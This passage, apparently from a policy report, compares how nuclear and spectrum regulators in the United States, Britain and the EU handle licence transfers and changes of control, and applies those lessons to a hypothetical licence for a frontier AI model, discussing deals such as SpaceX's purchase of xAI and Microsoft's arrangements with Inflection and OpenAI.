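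According to the regulator's guide, ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the new operator must show that it has the people, expertise and arrangements to run the site safely. ONR expects it to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, so that the site does not lose their knowledge. If the organisation is changing significantly, ONR may want a period of shadow working, in which the incoming operator works alongside the outgoing one before taking responsibility. The old licensee remains responsible until the agreed moment of transfer, and the site is never without a licence.

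ONR used this process at Hunterston B, a Scottish power station moving into decommissioning. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK's first AGR enters decommissioning*, officials signed the new licence for Nuclear Restoration Services, effective 1 April, at the same time as the revocation of EDF's licence, effective 31 March.

The extra demands of a new licence, compared with a transfer, are smaller in practice than they sound. ONR says its assessment will be proportionate and build on the evidence behind the existing licence. It reserves a fundamental review of design for new installations. When only the operator changes, it concentrates on the organisation, as the NRC does.

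The British system is the weaker one for share sales. If a new parent buys the licensed company, the company still holds the licence, so no transfer takes place. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires licensees to report any change in ownership of 5 per cent or more within ten days of learning about it, and smaller changes that bring a right to appoint a director. It passes this information to the government. It also expects a parent to help the licensee meet its obligations. But ONR's guide mentions no relicensing or ONR consent for a change of parent. Ministers can block a takeover under national security legislation, which is a different test from whether the new owner will run a safe site.

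| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A new operator takes over | The NRC consents and amends the existing licence | ONR grants a new licence and revokes the old one |
| A new owner buys the licensed company | The NRC must consent first | The licensee reports the change and keeps its licence |
| Time | Under six months for Energy Harbor | A few months to over a year for relicensing of all kinds |
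| Existing duties | Continue, and the NRC may add to them | Start again under the new licence |
| If the applicant meets the test | The NRC "will approve" | ONR may grant a licence |

The figures on time don't show that either system is faster. Britain's range includes new installations and changes to site boundaries as well as changes of operator, and the American figure comes from one uncontested case.

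The American system is better at preserving duties, because licence conditions stay in force unless the NRC removes them. In Britain, ONR must decide which approvals and directions issued under the old licence are still necessary, and only those carry over. ONR can therefore drop obsolete requirements and write conditions to suit the new operator, but it may also drop a useful requirement by mistake.

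The British system gives the regulator more freedom to refuse. An applicant has no statutory right of appeal against a refusal, although it can seek judicial review or ask ONR to review its process. An AI regulator would benefit from that freedom when a buyer meets every formal requirement but has a poor safety record elsewhere. A frontier model licence would probably work best if it combined the American rule on changes of control with the British practice of shadow working, since the people who monitor a model may know things about its failures that they never wrote down.

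### Objections to requiring consent

Requiring a regulator's consent delays transfers. By 1998, American utilities were restructuring quickly, and requests to transfer reactor licences had risen from two or three a year to more than 20 in the 1997 fiscal year. The NRC replaced its formal hearings for transfers with a simpler process and expected to finish routine cases within six to eight months of publishing notice. Twelve of the 16 commenters on the proposal strongly supported it, and most of those 12 came from the industry.

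Delay and the risk of refusal can also lower the price a seller receives. There seem to be no published estimates of the effect on reactor sales, but the cost of delay can be roughly calculated. If a buyer would pay $1 billion for a plant today and discounts future income at 8 per cent a year, a six-month wait reduces what it will pay now by about 4 per cent, and the seller keeps the plant's earnings in the meantime. That is a modest cost for an asset like the second Beaver Valley reactor, whose licence runs until 2047.

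A frontier model loses value much faster than a nuclear plant. If M loses half its value every year as better models appear, it will lose about 29 per cent (1 − 0.5^0.5) during a six-month wait. Company A could still sell access to M while it waited, but it would have good reason to complain. An AI regulator would therefore need to work much faster than the NRC, perhaps by vetting likely buyers before they agree on a deal.

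Other critics argue that consent rules achieve too little because the regulator almost always agrees. In 1998, the campaign group Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy called the new hearings "a pro forma exercise". A union representing workers at a nuclear plant feared "a rush to approval" that would prevent the union and the NRC from learning enough about a buyer. The NRC replied that its target of six to eight months applied only to routine cases, and that it could order a formal hearing if a serious factual dispute required one.

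David Leonardi, a licensed reactor operator, objected to the NRC's claim that transfers do not generally bring important changes in personnel, calling it "a dangerous assumption". He wanted every applicant to submit a plan for keeping critical staff. The NRC accepted that the loss of key people could justify refusing a transfer or attaching conditions to it, but declined to add that requirement to a rule about hearing procedures. Leonardi's proposal seems even better suited to AI companies, because their engineers can move to a rival within weeks.

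The claim that approval is a formality is hard to test because there seems to be no published count of refusals. Even a high approval rate would not prove it, since buyers who expect a refusal may never apply, and others may withdraw or improve their offer before a decision. Energy Harbor's case supports both sides to some extent. Vistra took over a $400 million funding commitment and accepted a permanent new condition, which it might not have done without a review. But nobody outside the NRC contested the application, and the staff were willing to approve it with information missing.

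The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked for an even narrower review. It wanted the NRC to consider only finances and decommissioning funds when a deal changed only ownership. The NRC refused, saying that a change of owner can raise other legal questions, such as foreign control. An AI regulator should expect a similar request and would have stronger reasons to refuse, because a new owner can have the weights copied elsewhere.

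### The 2026 overhaul of American nuclear rules

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. By 15 July 2026, the revision had not changed 10 CFR 50.80, which was last amended in August 2007. That March, the NRC had extended the hearing procedures for transfers to cover licences under its new framework for advanced reactors.

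The pending proposals also seem to leave the consent rule unchanged. The list of rules in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, last updated in March, has no entry devoted to licence transfers, although it includes an exception to the bar on foreign ownership. The main reactor proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists no change to transfers among its major provisions.

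In March 2026, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* proposed faster procedures for contested cases. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*, opponents of a transfer would still have 20 days to request a hearing, compared with 30 days in other proceedings. Meanwhile, the NRC continued to apply the consent rule, and in May it published a notice on an indirect transfer of control at Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona (NRC, 2026). The deadline for final rules fell in late November, so the wording of 10 CFR 50.80 could have changed since July.

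## How do spectrum regulators decide, and what do they ask for in return?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses most radio use in the United States, must find that a transfer would serve the public interest before approving it. This test gives the FCC much more room to bargain than the NRC, which mainly checks whether a reactor's new holder is qualified. The FCC can require a buyer to build a network faster, or a seller to set money aside for its creditors. In 2025, companies seeking its approval also promised changes to their employment policies and news coverage. European Union law gives regulators far less freedom to refuse a transfer.

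### Why companies trade radio licences

Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other, so governments often give one company exclusive use of a band of frequencies in an area. Bands that suit mobile phones are scarce, and the United States has auctioned licences for them since 1994. A winner may later run short of money, change its plans or find a rival willing to pay more for the licence than the winner thinks it is worth. If the winner can sell the licence, the frequencies go to a company that will use them, and the government doesn't have to take the licence back and hold another auction. In a press release from the FCC (2026), its chairman, Brendan Carr, described auctions and private sales as a "two-part play" to free up spectrum.

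In a spectrum sale, the buyer is paying for the licence itself. If the FCC refuses the transfer, the buyer has no right to transmit, and neighbouring spectrum users would soon notice the interference if it did. A frontier model's weights work equally well without a licence, so an AI regulator's refusal helps only if the buyer doesn't already have the weights.

### What section 310(d) requires

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act of 1934 requires the FCC's prior consent for share sales, asset sales and involuntary transfers. It begins in almost the same words as the nuclear rule.

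The FCC applies a different test for consent. It must find that the transfer will serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and the applicants must prove that the public will benefit.

The FCC must also treat the buyer as a new applicant for the licence under section 308 of the Act. It considers the buyer's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability, so the buyer can't rely on the seller's earlier approval.

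The statute, as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 310. License ownership restrictions*, limits this discretion by barring the FCC from considering whether a transfer to someone other than the proposed buyer would serve the public better. Congress added the ban in 1952, after the FCC had experimented with letting rival bidders match the terms of a station's sale. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator could not block Company B's purchase of model M just because it preferred Company C. That would make it harder for the regulator to steer models towards political allies, but it would also stop the regulator from choosing the bidder with the best security if Company B's security was good enough.

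### From application to order

FCC staff check that an application is complete, then publish a notice inviting objections. For AT&T's purchase of licences from EchoStar, a satellite and mobile phone company, the notice from the FCC (2025) gave opponents 30 days to file petitions. The companies then had 15 days to respond, and the opponents had 10 more to reply.

The analysis follows a set order, which the FCC's *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026) sets out before approving a second EchoStar sale, to SpaceX:

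1. The FCC checks that the parties are qualified and that the deal complies with the law and its own rules.
2. It looks for harm to the public, especially to competition. Its review is somewhat broader than the Justice Department's antitrust review of the same deal.
3. It weighs the benefits, which the applicants must show are more likely than not.
4. It considers whether conditions could prevent the harms or secure the benefits. If the deal still doesn't pass, or an important factual dispute remains, the FCC must send the application to a hearing.

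The first step, checking the buyer's qualifications, can be brief. A group called Frequency Forward asked for a hearing on SpaceX's qualifications, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party could influence Elon Musk. The FCC found that the articles the group cited did not support the claim, noted that it had previously found SpaceX qualified, and refused the hearing. Most of the FCC's order concerns what SpaceX would do with the spectrum.

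The FCC aims to finish its review within 180 days of asking for public comment, but it calls this "an informal benchmark" and can stop the clock at any time. In 2014, it did so for two of the largest mergers then before it. American Action Forum's *A Look Inside The Complicated FCC Transaction Review Process* (2014) criticised these pauses as part of a slow and unpredictable process. AT&T's purchase took 224 days from the notice to the order, although a 43-day government shutdown began the day after the notice.

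The FCC's approval normally lapses unless the parties complete the deal within 180 days. The agency waived that limit for SpaceX, whose purchase has two steps. A bank-run trust first takes the licences for SpaceX's benefit, and SpaceX itself is expected to receive them around 30 November 2027. An AI regulator should be more reluctant to grant such a waiver, because a buyer's owners, staff and security could all change in 18 months.

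### Reorganisations and leases

The FCC reviews some transfers less strictly. Under section 309 of the Act, reproduced by GovInfo, the usual 30-day wait after public notice doesn't apply to a transfer with no "substantial change in ownership or control". For many wireless licences, the FCC accepts notification after such a transfer has happened. The NRC was stricter with Vistra, which needed prior consent to put its own new subsidiaries above a reactor's owner in its corporate structure.

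The FCC's approach suits radio, because the frequencies stay the same whichever subsidiary holds the licence. It would suit a frontier model only if the weights and the people guarding them also stayed in place, which isn't certain when M moves to a sister company.

A company can also lease spectrum. If the licence holder remains in control and responsible for compliance, the parties generally only have to notify the FCC. If control passes to the company leasing the spectrum, they need the FCC's approval. AT&T used the first kind of lease for some of EchoStar's frequencies while its application to buy them was pending. By 17 November 2025, six months before the FCC approved the purchase, AT&T had announced that it was using the frequencies. The FCC later said that AT&T had put them into service at 23,000 sites within weeks.

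In the FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), staff treated AT&T's rapid deployment of the spectrum it had leased as evidence that it would use the rest too, so leasing early helped the buyer's case. The lease did little harm, because AT&T would have had to stop transmitting if the FCC had refused the sale. Company B could not return M's weights as reliably, because it could keep a copy. An AI regulator could safely allow the equivalent of a lease if Company A kept the weights on its own machines and Company B only sent requests to them.

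### Trading in Europe

Under the EU's 2018 telecoms code, by contrast, member states must let companies transfer or lease most spectrum rights if the original conditions still apply, and must use the least burdensome procedure possible. They can refuse a transfer only if there is a clear risk that the new holder won't be able to meet those conditions. They can still act to protect competition, and they may exclude rights that a company received free of charge or for broadcasting. Companies must notify the national regulator of a planned transfer, and the regulator makes it public.

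The code also prevents a regulator from refusing a lease if the original holder agrees to remain liable for the conditions. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, similarly lets holders of many licences lease their spectrum without its consent, and the licence holder stays responsible. For mobile spectrum, Ofcom can still refuse an outright transfer that would distort competition.

The European test fits the invented licence for M quite well. The regulator would ask whether Company B could meet the five conditions in Company A's licence. But making the original holder liable works only if that holder can control what happens. Company A could promise to remain responsible for M's security, but it would have no practical way to protect a copy on Company B's servers.

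### EchoStar sells its spectrum

EchoStar's sales show how much an American regulator can change when it approves a transfer. In 2019, Dish, now an EchoStar subsidiary, promised to build a new national 5G network as part of the settlement that allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint. The FCC wrote the promise into Dish's licences in 2020 and also barred Dish from selling many of them for six years without FCC approval.

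Dish and its affiliates spent more than $13 billion on the network but attracted too few customers. In 2025, after SpaceX complained that Dish "barely uses" some of its spectrum, Carr threatened to revoke the licences. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) concludes that he "essentially forced" the sales. EchoStar was also short of money and had delayed about $500 million in interest payments in the spring of 2025.

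EchoStar announced the sale to AT&T on 26 August 2025 and signed with SpaceX on 7 September. EchoStar learned in a letter dated 8 September that the FCC was dropping its two investigations, according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025). The FCC could not lawfully compare SpaceX with other possible buyers when it reviewed the sale. But the FCC's threat, which SpaceX's complaint had helped to prompt, had already helped to put the spectrum on the market.

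FCC staff approved both of EchoStar's spectrum sales on 12 May 2026. AT&T paid $23 billion for about 50 megahertz. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026) gives the total for the two sales as $42.6 billion, so the 65 megahertz going to SpaceX sold for about $19.6 billion, much of it in SpaceX shares.

The FCC replaced EchoStar's construction deadlines with new ones for each buyer. AT&T must offer service on the 600 MHz band to at least 75 per cent of the population in each licence area within ten years of closing. The company had offered to cover only 40 per cent of each area, though within five years. SpaceX may use satellites to meet its targets, whereas EchoStar's licences required a network on the ground.

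Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reports that a federal judge, at the Justice Department's request, released Dish from its commitment to build and run a new national network. T-Mobile and an association of rural carriers had wanted the FCC to take back licences that EchoStar had not fully used, but FCC staff replied that the rules did not forbid the sale of such licences. So a regulator's consent doesn't necessarily preserve a licence condition, because a regulator that wants a deal to go ahead may drop the condition when it approves the deal.

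Liberty Latin America had bought some of EchoStar's licences for ground-based mobile networks in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. It argued that EchoStar had given up protection for its satellite service on the same frequencies as part of that sale, and wanted the FCC to hold SpaceX to this. The FCC found no sign of such an agreement, and said that even if there were one, it would bind only EchoStar and would not "run with the license" to a new holder. Likewise, if Company A has promised a partner that it will limit how it uses M, an AI regulator shouldn't assume that the promise binds Company B.

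### The $2.4 billion fund

The most unusual condition applied to the seller. Dish's wireless subsidiary had told tower owners, builders and fibre companies that it no longer had to honour their contracts. It also said it would receive none of the sale proceeds, because other EchoStar subsidiaries owned the licences. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) puts the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion.

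The FCC required EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a trust fund for these companies within 30 days of closing. The fund pays only claims that the parties settle or a court upholds, so the FCC doesn't have to decide who is right. The FCC justified the requirement by saying that its licence conditions had obliged EchoStar to build the network. EchoStar had argued that any such requirement would be illegal. After the approval, it complained of an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition" in a statement quoted in Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar’s spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*.

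On 30 June, the wireless subsidiary and several sister companies filed for bankruptcy. Their filings raised the possibility that the fund would have to repay an $8.8 billion loan from another EchoStar company, more than three times what the fund would hold. EchoStar paid the money into the fund on 28 July, the day the AT&T sale closed. Two days later, the FCC issued a further order excluding all claims on the fund by EchoStar, its affiliates and anyone they had passed a claim to. It could act quickly because its May order had reserved the power to change the fund's terms. An AI regulator that attaches conditions to a sale would need the same power, because the parties may find a way round the original wording within weeks.

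EchoStar's pay-television subsidiary had left bankruptcy by early October (SatNews, *EchoStar’s DISH DBS Exits Chapter 11 Reorganization Following $4.35 Billion Debt Reduction*, 2026). EchoStar's wireless subsidiary was still in mediation with tower companies in early November (Neenan, *EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected*, 2026).

### Concessions that have little to do with the licence

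Critics of the public-interest test say it lets the FCC demand almost anything from a company that needs its consent. Skorup and Koopman, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, argue that Congress and the courts have rarely limited how the FCC interprets "public interest". When the FCC's commissioners approved CenturyLink's purchase of Level 3 in 2017, they disagreed over whether the order restated the existing standard or changed it, according to JD Supra.

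Two approvals in 2025 gave the critics new examples. One was for Verizon's purchase of Frontier, a fibre broadband company, for $20 billion including debt. On 15 May, Verizon told Carr in a letter that it would end its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and FCC staff approved the purchase the next day. The staff cited Verizon's plan to extend fibre to at least a million more homes a year. Carr argued that ending the DEI programmes was also a public benefit, because he thought such programmes could involve unlawful discrimination. Critics replied that other agencies and the courts already enforce discrimination law, and that Verizon's employment policies were irrelevant to whether it should control Frontier's licences.

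The second approval was for a merger between Skydance, a film company, and Paramount, whose CBS network owns 28 licensed television stations. Skydance promised that CBS would reflect a range of political viewpoints, that an ombudsman would examine complaints of bias for at least two years, and that the merged company would have no DEI programmes. The commissioners approved the $8 billion deal by two votes to one on 24 July 2025. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. Carr said the lawsuit had played no part in the review.

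Carr argued that broadcasters must serve the public in return for using public airwaves, and that they had lost the public's trust. Anna Gomez, the Democratic commissioner who dissented, said the promises gave the government control of editorial decisions and violated the First Amendment. Carr's argument connects the promises to the licence better than anything in the Verizon case, since a broadcasting licence is permission to put programmes on the air. But this connection makes the demand more dangerous, because the government gains influence over what journalists say about it.

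Both companies called their promises voluntary, which makes them hard to challenge. Farr (2018) argues in *Brace Yourself, Voluntary Commitments Are Coming* that such commitments are rulemaking in disguise and largely escape court review. A company that has just won approval for a merger has little reason to sue over the promises it made in return. Competitors and customers can object, but they may struggle to show that another company's promise has harmed them.

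The FCC's supporters answer that Congress chose the broad test. The Benton Institute's *FCC Transaction review* describes the review as the FCC's statutory duty, in a sector that governments have traditionally watched closely. The EchoStar fund is probably the best practical argument for the broad test. The seller's tower builders had a reasonable complaint, but nobody drafting a list of qualifications for licence holders would have thought to include paying them.

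The FCC has also refused demands unrelated to a deal. In the AT&T case, consumer groups asked it to stop AT&T and EchoStar from blocking or slowing lawful internet traffic and to make them unlock handsets. FCC staff declined because these issues were "not related to the instant transaction". They said that questions affecting the whole industry belonged in general rulemaking, where every company could comment. Verizon's employment promises would have failed this test of relevance, while the EchoStar fund passes it because the debts came from a duty in the licences. The principle is sound, but section 310(d) doesn't require the FCC to apply it consistently.

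### A closed list or a public-interest test for AI

An AI regulator could instead work from a closed list of qualifications, as the NRC largely does. For the sale of M, the list might require Company B to show that it can meet the licence's five conditions, and Company A to account for every copy it keeps. If both did so, the regulator would have to consent.

A closed list would make decisions faster and easier to predict, which matters because frontier models lose value quickly. A court could also check whether the regulator had followed the list. But the regulator could not block a sale over a danger that was not on the list. For example, Company B might already control two other frontier models, or plan to use M for something the original tests did not cover.

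A public-interest test would allow the regulator to respond to both problems. It would also allow the regulator to demand that Company B change its hiring, invest in a favoured region or adjust how M answers questions about politics. The last demand is the most worrying, because a widely used model can influence as many people as a television network, and outsiders can see changes to its answers much less easily than changes to a network's broadcasts.

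The closed list seems the better starting point, provided the regulator can add to it through published rules. The regulator could also have the power to refuse consent or attach conditions when a serious risk from the model or its new holder can't wait for a new rule. It would have to publish its reasons, and the companies and affected outsiders should be able to challenge them in court. Promises that a buyer calls voluntary should face the same limits. Otherwise, the regulator could obtain through negotiation what it had no power to order.

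For broadcasting, the FCC is considering a move in the other direction, from numerical limits on local station ownership to case-by-case review. It will vote on the change on 17 December 2026, according to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026). The current limits would remain as a baseline, but a broadcaster could exceed them by showing that its purchase would promote the public interest.

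## Which deals should count as a transfer?

A licensing law should count a deal as a transfer if someone gains control of the developer or gets a usable copy of the weights. It needs both tests because recent AI deals have involved one without the other. SpaceX bought xAI without having to move any weights, while Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's weights but doesn't control OpenAI. Both tests can miss a deal in which a buyer hires almost all of a developer's staff and leaves the licence with the developer, so the law needs a separate rule for such deals.

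### Control in law and control in fact

A shareholder with a majority of the votes in a company has control in law. Someone has control in fact if they can decide by other means what the company does, such as by paying its bills, choosing its staff or running its operations. Under section 310(d), the American rule on transferring radio licences, applicants can't pass either kind of control to someone else without the FCC's approval, according to a court opinion reproduced by Justia.

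Anyone who knows how the votes are divided can check who has control in law. To decide who has control in fact, the FCC asks six questions from its 1963 decision *Intermountain Microwave*. It used them against Dish, now part of EchoStar, in a dispute that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017).

Two companies, SNR and Northstar, had won licences with bids of $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. Both were formed within the two weeks before the deadline for entering the auction. Dish, which had annual revenue of $13 billion, held an indirect 85 per cent interest in each. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that Dish controlled both companies in fact. The dispute was about discounts rather than a licence transfer, but the FCC has used the same questions in many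 settings. The last column of the table adapts them to an AI developer.

| The FCC's question | What it found about Dish | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls daily operations? | Dish managed almost everything, from building towers to marketing | Who decides when to restrict or withdraw a model? |
| Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff? | The companies needed Dish's permission to pay anyone over $200,000 a year | Who appoints the security and monitoring teams? |
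| Does the company have free use of its facilities? | Dish could choose the wireless technology | Can the developer use its computing power without a supplier's agreement? |
| Who pays the expenses? | Dish supplied about 98 per cent of the money for the winning bids | Who pays for training and security? |
| Who receives the profits? | The companies had to repay billions in loans to Dish first | Who receives the revenue from the model? |
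| Who makes policy decisions? | Dish controlled the construction timetable and when the companies could be sold | Who decides which models to build and release? |

The FCC gave little weight to general clauses giving SNR and Northstar authority over their own staff and operations, because more specific clauses left Dish in charge. SNR and Northstar also had a single 30-day window, after five years, in which they could make Dish buy them out at a guaranteed return. The FCC concluded that they would have every reason to sell. An AI regulator would also need to read a developer's loan, cloud and option contracts, because the list of shareholders might not show who controls the developer.

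The court upheld the finding of control but called the FCC's reasoning about facilities "relatively thin", because small operators usually have to match an investor's technology. Many AI developers similarly depend on another company's chips or data centres, so this dependence shouldn't prove control by itself. The court also told the FCC to let SNR and Northstar try to renegotiate with Dish, because the FCC had not given them fair warning that it would deny them a chance to fix the problem. An AI regulator could avoid that dispute by publishing its questions and letting companies amend a contract before it refuses consent.

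### Buying the parent

Suppose that Company A belongs to a holding company, and Company B buys the holding company. A law that forbids Company A to transfer its licence without consent wouldn't cover this sale, because Company A has transferred nothing and still has the same immediate shareholder. But Company B can now appoint a new board at the holding company. That board can appoint a new one at Company A, which can halve the budget for guarding model M.

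American nuclear and radio rules cover indirect transfers, such as the sale of shares in a licensee's holding company, but British nuclear site licences don't. A frontier licensing law would need to cover them too, and it would have to count control in fact as well as share sales. Otherwise, another company could gain control without buying any shares, by lending the holding company a large sum on strict terms.

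### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), Elon Musk kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, and its contracts, debts and legal liabilities stayed separate from SpaceX's.

Under that structure, xAI kept its weights and staff, although SpaceX could now arrange to move either. Legal control passed to SpaceX, but this changed less than it would in most takeovers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the deal as one between "entities under common control". Musk held 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes before its planned share offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

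xAI's lenders had already had to decide what should count as a change of control. Its debt contracts could require early repayment after one, but they made an exception for "permitted holders". An analyst at the research firm CreditSights told Reuters that the exception included Musk and his affiliates, which would presumably cover SpaceX. The structure of the merger gave the companies further protection from having to refinance.

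A licensing law could copy the lenders' exception, since Musk could direct xAI both before and after the deal. But a regulator has different worries from a bondholder. The merger raised the price of xAI's bonds because SpaceX's finances were stronger, but a regulator that fined xAI might be unable to collect from SpaceX, because the structure protects the parent from its subsidiary's liabilities. The regulator could ask SpaceX for a funding guarantee, like the one Vistra took over with Energy Harbor's reactors. It would also want to know whether SpaceX's staff could now reach the weights. A short notice could cover both points without a full review of Musk's fitness to control xAI.

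### Microsoft hires Inflection's staff

In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer hires a developer's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft announced the best-documented example, with Inflection, on 19 March 2024. Inflection had built its own models and a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired almost the entire team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring.

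Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. Under British law, a merger brings two "enterprises" under common ownership or control, and an enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, whichever company carries them out. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only some ingredients of a business, not an enterprise. Inflection's employees had resigned individually to accept separate offers, no minimum number had to accept, and Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. Microsoft said it had taken the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued.

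The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected this argument. The team brought its projects, priorities and shared ways of working to Microsoft, so it could continue Inflection's consumer AI work there immediately. Microsoft could not have built an equivalent team by hiring people separately. The CMA thought the team and its know-how would have been enough without the licence, because AI products quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep developing them. It still cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

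The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not previously considered a hiring deal of this kind in practice. Vaithyanathan notes in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (2026) that Brazil also ordered a review because it considered the deal similar in substance to a conventional acquisition.

Microsoft hired the staff, and Inflection's shareholders kept the company. Inflection kept its model, Inflection 2.5, and planned to offer it to other businesses. Whether Microsoft received a copy of the weights is not public. Microsoft's licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, but the CMA removed the list of items from the published decision.

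The CMA asked what Microsoft had gained, but a licensing regulator would also have to ask what Inflection had lost. Microsoft agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a transition period to provide engineering and technical support. If Inflection had held a licence like Company A's, the deal would not have transferred it and might not have involved copying the weights. The conditions would still have applied to Inflection, but almost everyone who knew how to meet them would have worked for Microsoft.

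Companies have continued to use this structure. In December 2025, the chip maker Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models and is unrelated to xAI's Grok. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder and other staff, while Groq continued as a separate company. Vaithyanathan reports that the US Senate sought information about the deal because of concerns about competition in AI chips. Groq did not develop frontier models, so a frontier AI regulator would have had no reason to intervene. If a frontier lab made a deal on the same terms, its regulator would face the same problem as in the Inflection case.

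### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. Its stake was about 27 per cent when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it kept that stake when the companies changed their agreement in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* explains that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and that the Foundation's safety committee can halt new releases. Microsoft therefore has neither a majority stake nor the power to choose the board.

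Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's model weights. Under the October 2025 agreement, its rights to models and products run through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use, last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. That earlier limit does not apply to model weights, architecture or the code for running models, and Microsoft kept its rights to them.

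The amended agreement keeps that date but makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and lets OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). When Microsoft's right to use the models expires, any copy it holds will work as well as before. Neither announcement mentions deleting or returning the weights.

OpenAI has its weights and staff, and its foundation controls the board. Microsoft also has a right to the weights and can build its own products on them. If OpenAI's safety committee halted a model's release, it is unclear from the public terms whether Microsoft would have to stop using that model.

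### Why merger law misses minority stakes and cloud contracts

Merger law mostly covers deals that give one company control of another, but a company can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without control. Vaithyanathan counts eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities decided that nearly all of them fell outside merger law.

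The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows how this happens even under a fairly wide test. Britain recognises material influence, a level below control in law and control in fact, which means being able to influence a company's policy but not decide it. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so it could review the partnership in 2025 only if Microsoft had since moved up to control in fact.

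Microsoft had power over OpenAI because it had invested over $13 billion, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and for years had been its only supplier of computing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired him within days and offered jobs to any employee who wanted to follow, which most of the staff threatened to do. Altman was back at OpenAI before the end of the week. If the staff had left, Microsoft would have had OpenAI's team as well as rights to most of its technology, without buying the company.

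The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but not driven them. It found a high degree of influence overall, but OpenAI could still find other investors, make deals with other companies and develop its own models. A recent change to the computing contract, which let OpenAI use other suppliers more freely, also counted against a finding of control.

The CMA's review also came late. It did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019, partly because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing that investment had passed. The later investigation took almost 15 months, during which the companies renegotiated some of the terms under review. If a licensing regulator relied on the same test, a model could fall behind the frontier before the regulator decided whether a transfer had happened.

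Merger law also treats some deals as less of a threat to competition when they let more companies hold the weights. Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises that non-exclusive licences generally carry less merger risk, because the buyer can't cut off its rivals' access. That makes sense for competition but is worse for security, because every extra holder of the weights adds to the risk of theft. For example, OpenAI's freedom to use more cloud providers reduces its dependence on Microsoft, but probably also means that more companies store its models.

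### The case against a wide trigger

A rule requiring consent for any deal that gives someone influence over a developer would cover Microsoft's investment in 2019, but it would also cover much ordinary finance. Vaithyanathan, who sees benefits in earlier intervention, accepts that a standard wide enough to include scattered influence would also include ordinary investment.

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a credit facility with a group of banks. The CMA counted this new money among the reasons why OpenAI depended less on Microsoft. If each investor had needed a regulator's consent, the delay might have prolonged that dependence. Smaller developers would suffer more from such delays because they have less cash to keep them going while they wait.

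Spectrum regulation offers a precedent for narrowing a rule that covers too many deals. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) replaced the 1963 control test with a new one for spectrum leases, to remove what the FCC considered unnecessary obstacles to a market in spectrum. The FCC kept the old test for other purposes, including deciding eligibility for the discounts that SNR and Northstar claimed.

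The objection is strong against a consent requirement but much weaker against a duty to notify. Freshfields lists nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, that can already require companies to report significant stakes that don't give control. An AI regulator could collect the same information and require consent only for deals that change who controls the developer or who has the weights.

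### Three triggers compared

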